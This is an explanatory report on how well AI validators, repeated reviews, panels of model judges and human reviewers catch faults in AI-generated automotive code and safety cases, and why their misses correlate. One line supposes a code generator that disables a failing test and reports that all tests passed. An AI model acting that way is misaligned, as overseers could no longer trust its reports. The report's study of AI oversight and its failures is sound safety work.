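The CRBugBench models also often looked in the right file but missed the bug. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews, reported something about it in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. In one case from the search software Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

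Some faults are harder to find than others. On average, the SecPRBench models found about half of the logic errors but nearly three in four of the memory errors. They found about seven in ten flaws whose cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten when the cause was spread over five or more. The CRBugBench models also did worse on large changes and on changes meant to repair an earlier bug, perhaps because they mainly checked whether the repair worked. The missing leftward limit is a logic error, but an easy one to find because it is visible in a single line. A torque limit that fails only when another module sends an outdated speed would be harder to catch.

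### Findings that nobody has confirmed

None of these studies measured a false alarm rate. Each change had one known fault, so a finding that didn't match it might have been a false alarm or another real fault. *PROBE* (2026) had the same problem on a larger scale. It compared the findings of ten leading models with a list of 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed in 20 projects. The list left out any bugs that nobody had fixed by the end of the study. The models tended to agree with one another but not with the maintainers.

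CR-Bench-v2 used AI judges to assess whether each comment was useful. They rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, yet the tool caught only 8.1% of the known defects. Developers trying such a tool could easily like it without noticing how much it missed. Among the judges, GPT-5.4 gave every system its highest usefulness score and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave every system its lowest.

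The AUMOVIO pilot shows how a sensible rule can produce false alarms. According to *Generation and Verification*, the researchers wrote automatic checkers for coding rules that the company's engineers considered important, such as confirming that a pointer is valid before using it. They ran the checkers on 822 functions, comparing AI-written versions with the engineers' own code. On the coding rules for C, the human code averaged 2.45 violations per function, compared with 1.22 for the best model.

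The human code wasn't necessarily worse. Programmers often left out a check because another part of the program had already made it, but the checking tools couldn't detect that. The generated code repeated such checks everywhere, which helped it pass the tools but can take up memory and complicate timing in a car's small computers. Any validator that examines one function at a time could also mistake a safely omitted check for a fault.

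The pilot is weaker evidence about the verification tool itself. Nine developers used the assistant for two weeks and then answered a survey, and nobody logged what they did. Verification received four of the ten selections for most-used function, one more than generating code and one more than editing it. One developer said the assistant's output always conformed to the rules, five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never. Their caution was reasonable, because the favourable scores came from checkers that gave higher marks for the generator's habits.

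### Reviewing a safety case

A safety case is harder to check than code because nobody can run it. Engineers often draw one in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses a diagram to connect claims, called goals, to the reasoning and evidence that support them. For the lane-keeping function, a top goal might claim that steering torque never exceeds the limit the driver can overpower. Separate goals for left and right torque would sit below it, each with its own test results.

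Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review four such cases, including the safety case for a pump that delivers pain medication. They turned the GSN standard's advice to reviewers into a rubric with four parts:

- Can the reader follow each claim to its evidence?
- Is the diagram well formed, without circular arguments or unsupported claims?
- Is everything stated completely and clearly?
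- Is the argument convincing, or could a counter-argument defeat it?

Each model rated a case from 1 (no change needed) to 5 (completely flawed), described any problems and suggested improvements. The researchers ran every combination of model, case, rubric part and three styles of instruction five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were.

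In the pump's safety case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that a claim about preventing overdoses had no evidence below it. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported the same fault in a claim about underdoses, which did have evidence, apparently because the two claims had been given the same label by mistake. All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims, failed to list every duplicated label or referred to parts of the diagram that didn't exist. They also faulted the cases for lacking documents that the researchers hadn't given the models.

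Detailed steps and a worked example improved DeepSeek-R1's average from 2.92 to 1.95 on a scale where 1 is best. But the models' own ratings of the cases agreed with one another about as often as chance would predict. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they couldn't calculate a miss rate. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. For now, a supplier could reasonably use an AI validator to search a safety case for missing evidence, but there is no published miss rate to justify relying on a clean result.

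### Running the same check again

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues measured how consistently AI models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions and had 18 models answer each question six times.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it gave four answers to each of the four questions in a set. The average for those five models fell to 86%. This measure is much stricter than single-try accuracy. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 83% on a single try, but the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is only 33%.

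The errors were clustered. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right about 61% of the time. The actual figure was 86%, which implies that the models were reliable on most sets and repeatedly wrong on a few. An AI validator with the same pattern could catch most kinds of fault every time but regularly miss one kind, and its average miss rate would not show this.

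This also limits the benefit of repeating a review. In the CRBugBench study, GPT-5.6 sol caught about 57% of bugs in one review. Five of its reviews combined caught 62%, at more than five times the cost. If the misses had been independent, the five reviews would together have missed fewer than 2% of the bugs. Combining the reviews may have dropped some good findings, but most of the misses evidently recurred from one review to the next. Repetition can also increase false alarms. Three independent reviews that each wrongly flag 5% of sound items would together wrongly flag about 14%.

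The exam's percentages don't apply directly to code review. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A supplier would have to measure consistency on its own work.

### Faulty tests and unreliable reports

A supplier might measure its validator against its test suite, counting a miss whenever the validator passes code that fails a test. This works only if the tests are right. SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of AI coding ability, and people had screened its 500 programming tasks for problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Even if every task outside the audit was sound, that is at least 16% of the whole set,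 or about 82 tasks.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another widely used benchmark, are broken. When a validator and a test disagree, someone has to find out which is wrong before counting the result. Otherwise, the supplier may penalise a good validator or adjust it to agree with bad tests.

A generator could also supply misleading evidence. If the lane-keeping generator disables a failing test and reports that all tests passed, a validator that reads only the report will find no fault. The supplier should run the tests itself, on a system the generator can't alter, and give the validator those results.

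### How many faults a supplier would need to plant

A supplier can estimate a validator's miss rate by planting known faults in its code and counting how many the validator reports. Even if the validator reports them all, the result may be due to luck, so the supplier still has to work out how high the true miss rate could be.

Call the true miss rate p and the number of independent faults n. The chance of catching all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound, the supplier finds the value of p at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

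(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. To claim a miss rate of no more than one in a thousand, the supplier would need to test the validator on about 3,000 faults with no misses. A single miss raises the number of faults needed considerably.

| Highest miss rate claimed | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
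|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | about 47 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

By this measure, the published collections are small. Finding all 265 flaws in SecPRBench would support a claim that a validator's miss rate is at most about 1.1%. Even finding all 2,457 bugs in *PROBE* would not quite support a claim of one miss in a thousand.

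The faults also have to be independent. If the supplier plants the one-sided torque comparison 3,000 times with different variable names, it learns almost nothing about whether the validator finds other mistakes. If the validator misses a fault and the supplier rewrites the validator's instructions until it passes, the supplier needs a new set of faults to support its claim, because it has adjusted the validator to the old set.

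Testing alone may never provide enough confidence for the most dangerous systems. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones. An aircraft system, for example, may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. They argue that testing an AI system from the outside, without understanding how it works, gives very low confidence, and suggest surrounding it with other protection, such as a simple, thoroughly checked monitor that can override it. In the lane-keeping system, that could be a separate circuit that cuts the motor's power above 3 newton-metres in either direction. The validator could then miss the faulty comparison without endangering the driver.

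### Planted faults and real ones

The 3/n rule applies only to faults like the ones the supplier planted. Engineers plant mistakes they can imagine, usually small ones with a clear right answer, such as a reversed sign. Real faults may involve several files or depend on events happening in an unusual order. In the CRBugBench study, the odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines. Simple planted faults would therefore make the validator look better than it is.

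Sion and April had a fresh AI session write tests instead of reviewing code. The tests caught 95.4% of the faults the researchers had planted in three small programs, well above the scores in the table of real faults. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on planted faults alone.

Real faults from a project's history are more realistic, but they too are a selection, because they include only faults that somebody found. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the SecPRBench flaws may differ from undiscovered ones. CR-Bench-v2 also excluded defects that an AI model classified as impossible to infer from the code, which removed some of the hardest cases. Human programmers made almost all the older faults, and a generator may make different mistakes.

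The supplier could get a more accurate estimate by collecting the faults its own generator makes and adding any found later in vehicle tests. It could also have engineers read a random sample of the code the validator has passed. If they read 3,000 functions and find nothing wrong, the 3/n rule suggests that no more than about one in a thousand passed functions contains a fault those engineers would have recognised.

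## Why two AI tools can miss the same fault

A supplier whose AI validator misses too many faults might add a second validator. If each misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults will get past both. Independence means that a miss by one validator doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. But a fault that one validator misses is often difficult to detect, so the other will probably have trouble with it too. A fault that both validators miss is a shared miss.

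### The mathematics of shared misses

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out the mathematics for separately written programs that do the same job. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to methods of finding faults, which is what the supplier needs.

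Let θ(x) be the chance that a checker misses fault x. For an AI validator, this is the share of runs that would miss the fault if the supplier repeated the same review many times. θ(x) might be low for a reversed sign visible in one line, and high for a torque limit that fails only when another module sends an outdated speed. The average of θ over all faults, E[θ], is the validator's miss rate.

Now suppose that two validators of the same kind review the code separately, and neither sees the other's findings. For one particular fault, the chance that both miss it is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging over all faults gives the rate of shared misses, E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty differs from fault to fault, is by definition

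Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]²

Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

shared misses = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. So if some faults are harder to find than others, two checkers of the same kind will miss the same fault more often than the product predicts, even if they work entirely separately.

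Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the result to different kinds, which can be called A and B. The chance that both miss a particular fault is θA(x) × θB(x), and the average over all faults is

shared misses = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same faults and negative if each tends to catch the faults the other misses. When it is negative, the pair misses fewer faults than you would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates.

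Suppose 900 of 1,000 faults are easy to find and 100 are hard. A checker that misses 2% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones misses 98 faults, or 9.8%.

| Checkers | Easy faults that get through | Hard faults that get through | Share of all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 18 | 80 | 9.8% |
| Two of the same kind | 0.4 | 64 | 6.4% |
| One of them, plus a checker that misses 10% of both sorts | 1.8 | 8 | 0.98% |
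| One of them, plus a checker that misses 11% of easy faults and 1% of hard ones | 2 | 0.8 | 0.28% |

If two checkers of the same kind missed faults independently, they would both miss the same 0.96% of faults, but the true figure is 6.4%. When the first misses a fault, the second has a 66% chance of missing it too. Adding more copies reduces misses only slowly, and ten of these checkers together would still miss slightly more faults than the pair in the third row.

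The added checker in the third row misses 10% of faults on average, compared with 9.8% for the original, but it helps because it finds nine out of ten hard faults. Two copies of it would share only 1% of misses, so the supplier could do almost as well by using it twice. The benefit comes from its ability to find hard faults, which a checker can lack even if it differs from the original.

In the extreme case, a validator finds the same faults on every run and always misses the rest, so a second run adds nothing. The small gain from repeated reviews in the CRBugBench study suggests that real validators can come close to this.

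### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Long before they had AI tools, engineers hoped that separate teams would make independent mistakes. In N-version programming, each team writes its own version of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method is expensive with human programmers, but *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with it again.

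The best-known test of the idea appeared in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

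Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times.

Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer handled only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. The one-sided torque limit is the same sort of mistake. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so local teaching doesn't explain them.

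The result angered some supporters of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students criticised the "casual programming process" and said a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In their own experiment, programmers had removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. In their own data, seemingly unrelated faults had often made programs fail on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs, written by a method closely related to the one used at UCLA. A group including John Kelly, one of the critics, had analysed those programs and also rejected independence. The NASA study is the best answer to the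 complaint about casual programming, but the original experiment still has limits. Its 27 programs were short, at most 1,004 lines each, and Knight and Leveson claimed their result only for the problem they had studied.

They also never said that extra versions were useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three of the 27 programs, deciding by vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. Some groups, though, were considerably worse than some single programs. A buyer will own one particular group, so it can't count on getting the average.

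The dispute later turned to cost. *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, by Popov and Strigini, describes opponents who think better engineering of a single program would bring similar benefits with less complexity, and supporters who reply that nobody has proved this. A supplier deciding whether to buy a second validator or improve the first faces much the same choice.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

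Two language models from different companies may be less independent than two groups of students, because developers often train them on similar text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time.

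Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key could also make two good models look wrong together. But Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A supplier that pairs the two best validators on the market might therefore get two tools that miss the same faults.

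Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark other models' work. The judging model inflated the scores of less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An AI validator that misreads a requirement in the same way as the generator would likewise pass the faulty code.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far two models' answers agreed beyond what their accuracy would predict. They then had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and similarity mattered even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice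 version of the questions (51% against 41%). They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Those were older models answering general questions, so the figures don't apply directly to code review. But they show why a company shouldn't assume the generator and the validator are independent just because they have different names.

### How many opinions a panel contains

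A supplier might try to solve the problem with a larger panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The number of independent votes that a panel of n judges is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. A correlation of 1 means that the judges always err together, and 0 means that their errors are unrelated. Kohli measured 0.391 on the main set of tasks, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no panel could be worth more than about 2.6, however large it was.

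When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. A release board could easily put too much trust in a report that nine AI validators found no fault.

Kohli also checked whether the judges were failing because people find the questions ambiguous, but disagreement among people explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main set. Language models evidently share some difficulties that people don't have, which is a reason to keep a person among the checkers.

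The best single judge did about as well as Kohli's panel or better, but panels can sometimes improve accuracy. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 judge configurations that were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet its panel was more accurate than any individual judge. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family made the votes more independent than adding a new set of instructions did.

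### A different design with the same errors

Two AI tools can also differ in how they work. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested tools that score work such as essays and chatbot replies against a rubric, or list of criteria. One tool, Jev, chooses among permitted answers and gives a probability for each, but writes no explanation. The others were language models that reason before answering. Rao and Callison-Burch expected the different designs to make mistakes in different places.

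The researchers took 84 of Jev's most confident errors and examined what three language models had decided in the same cases. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second tool of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. They also simulated sending the less certain cases to a language model. In the main tests, this improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the most favourable cut-off.

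In this study, an error is a disagreement with human raters, who often disagreed with each other. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on work rated by several people, 62 were on work the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the rubric left out. If so, the tools made the same errors partly because they all had the same incomplete instructions. A supplier could fix that cause of shared misses by writing a better requirement, but not by buying another model.

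### Why a less similar model may barely help

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (November 2026) separated the effect of similarity from that of accuracy in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 models judge whether statements were true and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. Most of their results come from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

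With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Their formula explains how this can happen. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

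shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The covariance result also implies that making two validators more accurate can reduce their shared misses more than making them less correlated. Suppose each validator misses 9.8% of faults. With a correlation of 0.36 between their misses, they both miss the same 4.1% of faults. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving both miss rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 1.9%. Replacing an accurate validator with a less accurate one for the sake of variety could easily increase the share of faults that both miss.

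Gorbett and colleagues also tested a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about two opposite statements, such as "x is greater than y" and "x is less than y", exactly one of which was true. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. The supplier could ask its validators separately whether the code limits leftward torque and whether it fails to. If both answered yes to both questions, neither would be reliable on that point. But the check would miss the error if both validators answered both questions wrongly, because their answers would not contradict each other.

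### What the second checker should change

Buying the second tool from another vendor changes the model and some of its training. The evidence suggests that this usually makes the two tools' errors less correlated, but not by enough to justify multiplying their miss rates as if they were independent. The second model may also be a weaker checker, as it was in Sion and April's experiment. The supplier should choose a second vendor mainly for the faults its model finds, and treat its difference from the first as a secondary benefit.

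Two checkers can also miss the same fault because they share misleading information, such as the description and comment in the Selenium case. Giving the second checker different information removes this cause. Besides withholding the generator's explanation, the supplier could give the second checker records that the first never had, such as records of faults in earlier cars. No published study appears to have measured how much this reduces shared misses between AI validators.

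Keeping information from a checker can make it less effective. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because this would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. An AI validator without the design notes might likewise flag sound code or miss a requirement that makes no sense.

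There is better evidence for changing the method. In an experiment on railway signalling software, students looked for faults in two programs. Some read the code and others ran tests. The researchers had planted eight faults in each program, all taken from mistakes found at real signalling contractors. Data from 27 readers and 36 testers allowed Littlewood and colleagues to estimate how different pairs would do:

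| Pair | Faults that both would miss |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% |

On average, a reader missed 42.6% of the faults and a tester missed 48.3%. If their misses had been independent, a pair of one reader and one tester would have missed 20.6%, but these pairs missed fewer. The two methods had different strengths. One fault was missed by 15% of readers and 94% of testers, and another by 78% of readers and 19% of testers.

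This set of faults is small, and the result differed between the programs. In one of them, the mixed pair did slightly worse than independence predicts, but still better than two readers or two testers. Littlewood and colleagues also prove more generally that if two methods would leave equal shares of faults when each is used twice, using each once will leave fewer, unless exactly the same faults are hard to detect with both.

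The lane-keeping supplier could therefore have an AI validator read the torque code and a conventional test program run it. Formal proof would be a third method. But the benefit of using different methods can disappear if the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, as in the hypothetical pipeline. Knight and Leveson raised the same concern about people, since whoever prepares the test data may overlook the same cases as the programmers. They cited a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

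A physical test provides evidence that doesn't depend on how a language model interprets a comment or a minus sign. An engineer can put the steering motor on a bench, request 5 newton-metres in each direction and measure the torque it produces. Two validators working from the requirement might both accept a torque limit that is too low for the road, but a test on a real bend could expose the fault.

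Physical tests are slow, and they cover only the conditions someone thought to include. If the supplier takes its list of conditions from the generator, the bench test may also miss the leftward case. A fault that appears only when two messages arrive in an unusual order could also go undetected through months of driving. For the left-hand torque fault, though, a few minutes of bench testing with an engineer's list of conditions would probably be more useful than a third AI review.

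### Measuring shared misses

The supplier can test a pair of checkers by giving both the same known faults and counting how many both miss. The sample doesn't have to be huge if the dependence is strong. Out of 300 faults like those in the worked example, two independent checkers would both miss about three, while two checkers of the same kind would both miss about 19. As with a single checker, the faults must resemble those the generator makes.

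Proving that shared misses are extremely rare is much harder. A supplier with two validators that each miss one fault in a thousand might want to claim that the pair misses one in a million. By the 3/n rule, confirming this directly would take about three million independent faults with no shared misses. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. They also conclude that arguments from judgement are too weak to let engineers assume independence.

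### A maker and a checker built on one model

The same mathematics applies to a generator and the validator that reviews its work. Let m(x) be the chance that the generator makes mistake x. The chance that the mistake gets through is m(x) × θ(x), and its average over all possible mistakes is

E[m]E[θ] + Cov(m, θ)

The covariance is positive if the generator tends to make the mistakes that the validator tends to miss. A shared foundation model is a plausible cause, because a gap in its training could affect both tools. Sharing a model doesn't prove that the covariance is positive, however, since further training and different information can give the tools different weaknesses.

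Waymo's Driver and Critic, for example, come from the same foundation model. But they do different jobs, and the Critic works from records of completed drives, so it may be able to use how an encounter with a cyclist ended to judge a decision the Driver had to make at the start. Waymo hasn't published how often the two miss the same fault, and nobody outside the company has shown that their common origin has caused the Critic to miss dangerous driving.

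Repeated correction can also raise a checker's miss rate. In the worked example, the first review finds 902 of the 1,000 faults. If the generator repairs them all correctly, 98 remain, and 80 of those are hard. The code now has far fewer faults, but a second review by the same kind of validator would miss about 66% of those left. Any company that trains or corrects a generator with its own validator could see the same effect, so it should measure the validator again on the remaining faults. For Waymo, that would mean collecting cases of bad driving that riders, staff or other road users noticed independently, and counting how many the Critic also flagged.

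## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

A supplier that can't rely on its AI validators may add a person who reads the result and signs. The signature closes the oversight gap only if four conditions hold:

- **Time.** The reviewer has long enough to read the change itself, not only its description.
- **Competence.** The reviewer knows the code and the car well enough to recognise a fault.
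- **Access to the underlying evidence.** The reviewer can open the code, the tests and the raw results behind the validator's summary.
- **Authority to refuse.** A refusal stops the release, and the reviewer doesn't risk a job or a pay rise by refusing.

AI tools can undermine these conditions without anyone noticing. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes a team of AI agents to support human review, gives an example. An agent links a code change to the wrong issue, and the developer who wrote the change accepts the link. Another agent then uses that link to choose reviewers, who have the wrong expertise. The records show a human review, but the reviewers weren't competent to do it.

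### Automation bias

Even a competent reviewer with enough time may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated this in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, while others did the monitoring themselves. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and participants could check it against other indicators that were always right.

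The participants without the computer did better at monitoring. Those with the computer missed events that it failed to announce, which psychologists call errors of omission. They also made errors of commission, following the computer's wrong recommendations when these contradicted their training and the other indicators.

A reviewer on the lane-keeping project may approve an unnecessary repair if the validator wrongly reports that a number might grow too large for its variable. The reviewer may also approve a torque limit that works in only one direction if the validator doesn't report the fault.

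Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites their work to argue that the bias comes from the way attention works, not mere carelessness. A supplier therefore can't expect much from telling reviewers to be careful.

After several outages of its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon described what looks like an error of commission. It said that in one incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false.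 Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a CNBC report of an internal note promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. That phrase could mean many things, so the approval rule remains unconfirmed.

### Experiments on code review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI review affects the person who reads it. The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers worked without AI in a third of the reviews and started from a ChatGPT review in another third. In the rest, they started from a list of every planted fault, which the researchers had written and presented as AI output.

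ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked without AI, so they added few faults of their own. They also concentrated on the places ChatGPT had flagged. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers without AI. ChatGPT missed some serious faults, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

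The experiment was too small to rule out that ChatGPT's review roughly halved or doubled the odds of finding a fault. Many of the planted faults concerned documentation or structure rather than behaviour. ChatGPT was running GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. A better validator would give reviewers a longer list to start from, but if they still checked mainly the places it flagged, they would rarely find what it had missed.

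Accurate AI help improved the reviews. Developers who received a complete list of the planted faults usually kept all of it, so their final reviews typically contained every fault. But they saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

The developers without AI still missed half the faults, a slightly larger share than the code readers missed in the railway signalling experiment. Both experiments used small programs with planted faults, so they don't give a general miss rate for human reviewers. Yang and colleagues' study doesn't give one either, because they deliberately chose equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and bugs that reviewers had missed.

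Reviewers may also believe they are being more careful than they are. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. The label made participants look at complex code for up to 60% longer. Many said they read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length as they did without the label. Shorter jumps would have suggested closer reading. The researchers didn't count how many faults participants found, so the extra time may still have helped.

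Participants who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. Seven of the 32 treated the prompt shown with the code as a requirement and checked the code against it. That would be risky on the lane-keeping project if the engineer's prompt had left out the left-hand limit. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers shifted their attention from the code to the tests when they thought a machine had written the patch. Passing those tests would be weak evidence that the patch is correct if the same generator wrote both.

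Everyday review seems less thorough than review in these experiments. In a survey of 116 people reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Careful readers reported this less often (a correlation of −0.53), but the data are self-reported and don't prove that careful reading was the cause. The manual review that most LeadDev respondents reported may therefore include a lot of skimming.

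*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts who checked AI-generated data analyses. They began by asking what the tool had done, and when something looked wrong, they examined whether the result made sense. This habit could produce errors of omission, because a plausible analysis with a hidden fault might never prompt the second check.

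No published experiment appears to have measured how many safety faults engineers catch in AI-written code after an AI validator has passed it.

### Experiments in medicine

Medicine has more controlled trials than engineering, because researchers can invent a patient, put errors into the AI's advice and score the doctor's answer. These trials show how trained professionals react to plausible but wrong advice, though the percentages don't transfer to engineering because diagnosis is very different from checking a torque limit.

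*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others; the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

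The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference could reflect the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that allows a comparison with unaided work. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy below its starting level. The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong answers. Reviewers therefore need access to the code itself, even when an AI validator gives a fluent account of why it is safe.

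Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
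|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

People can also fail to benefit from good advice, and a reviewer who overrules a sound AI verdict can make the outcome worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked with or without a language model. Those with the model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

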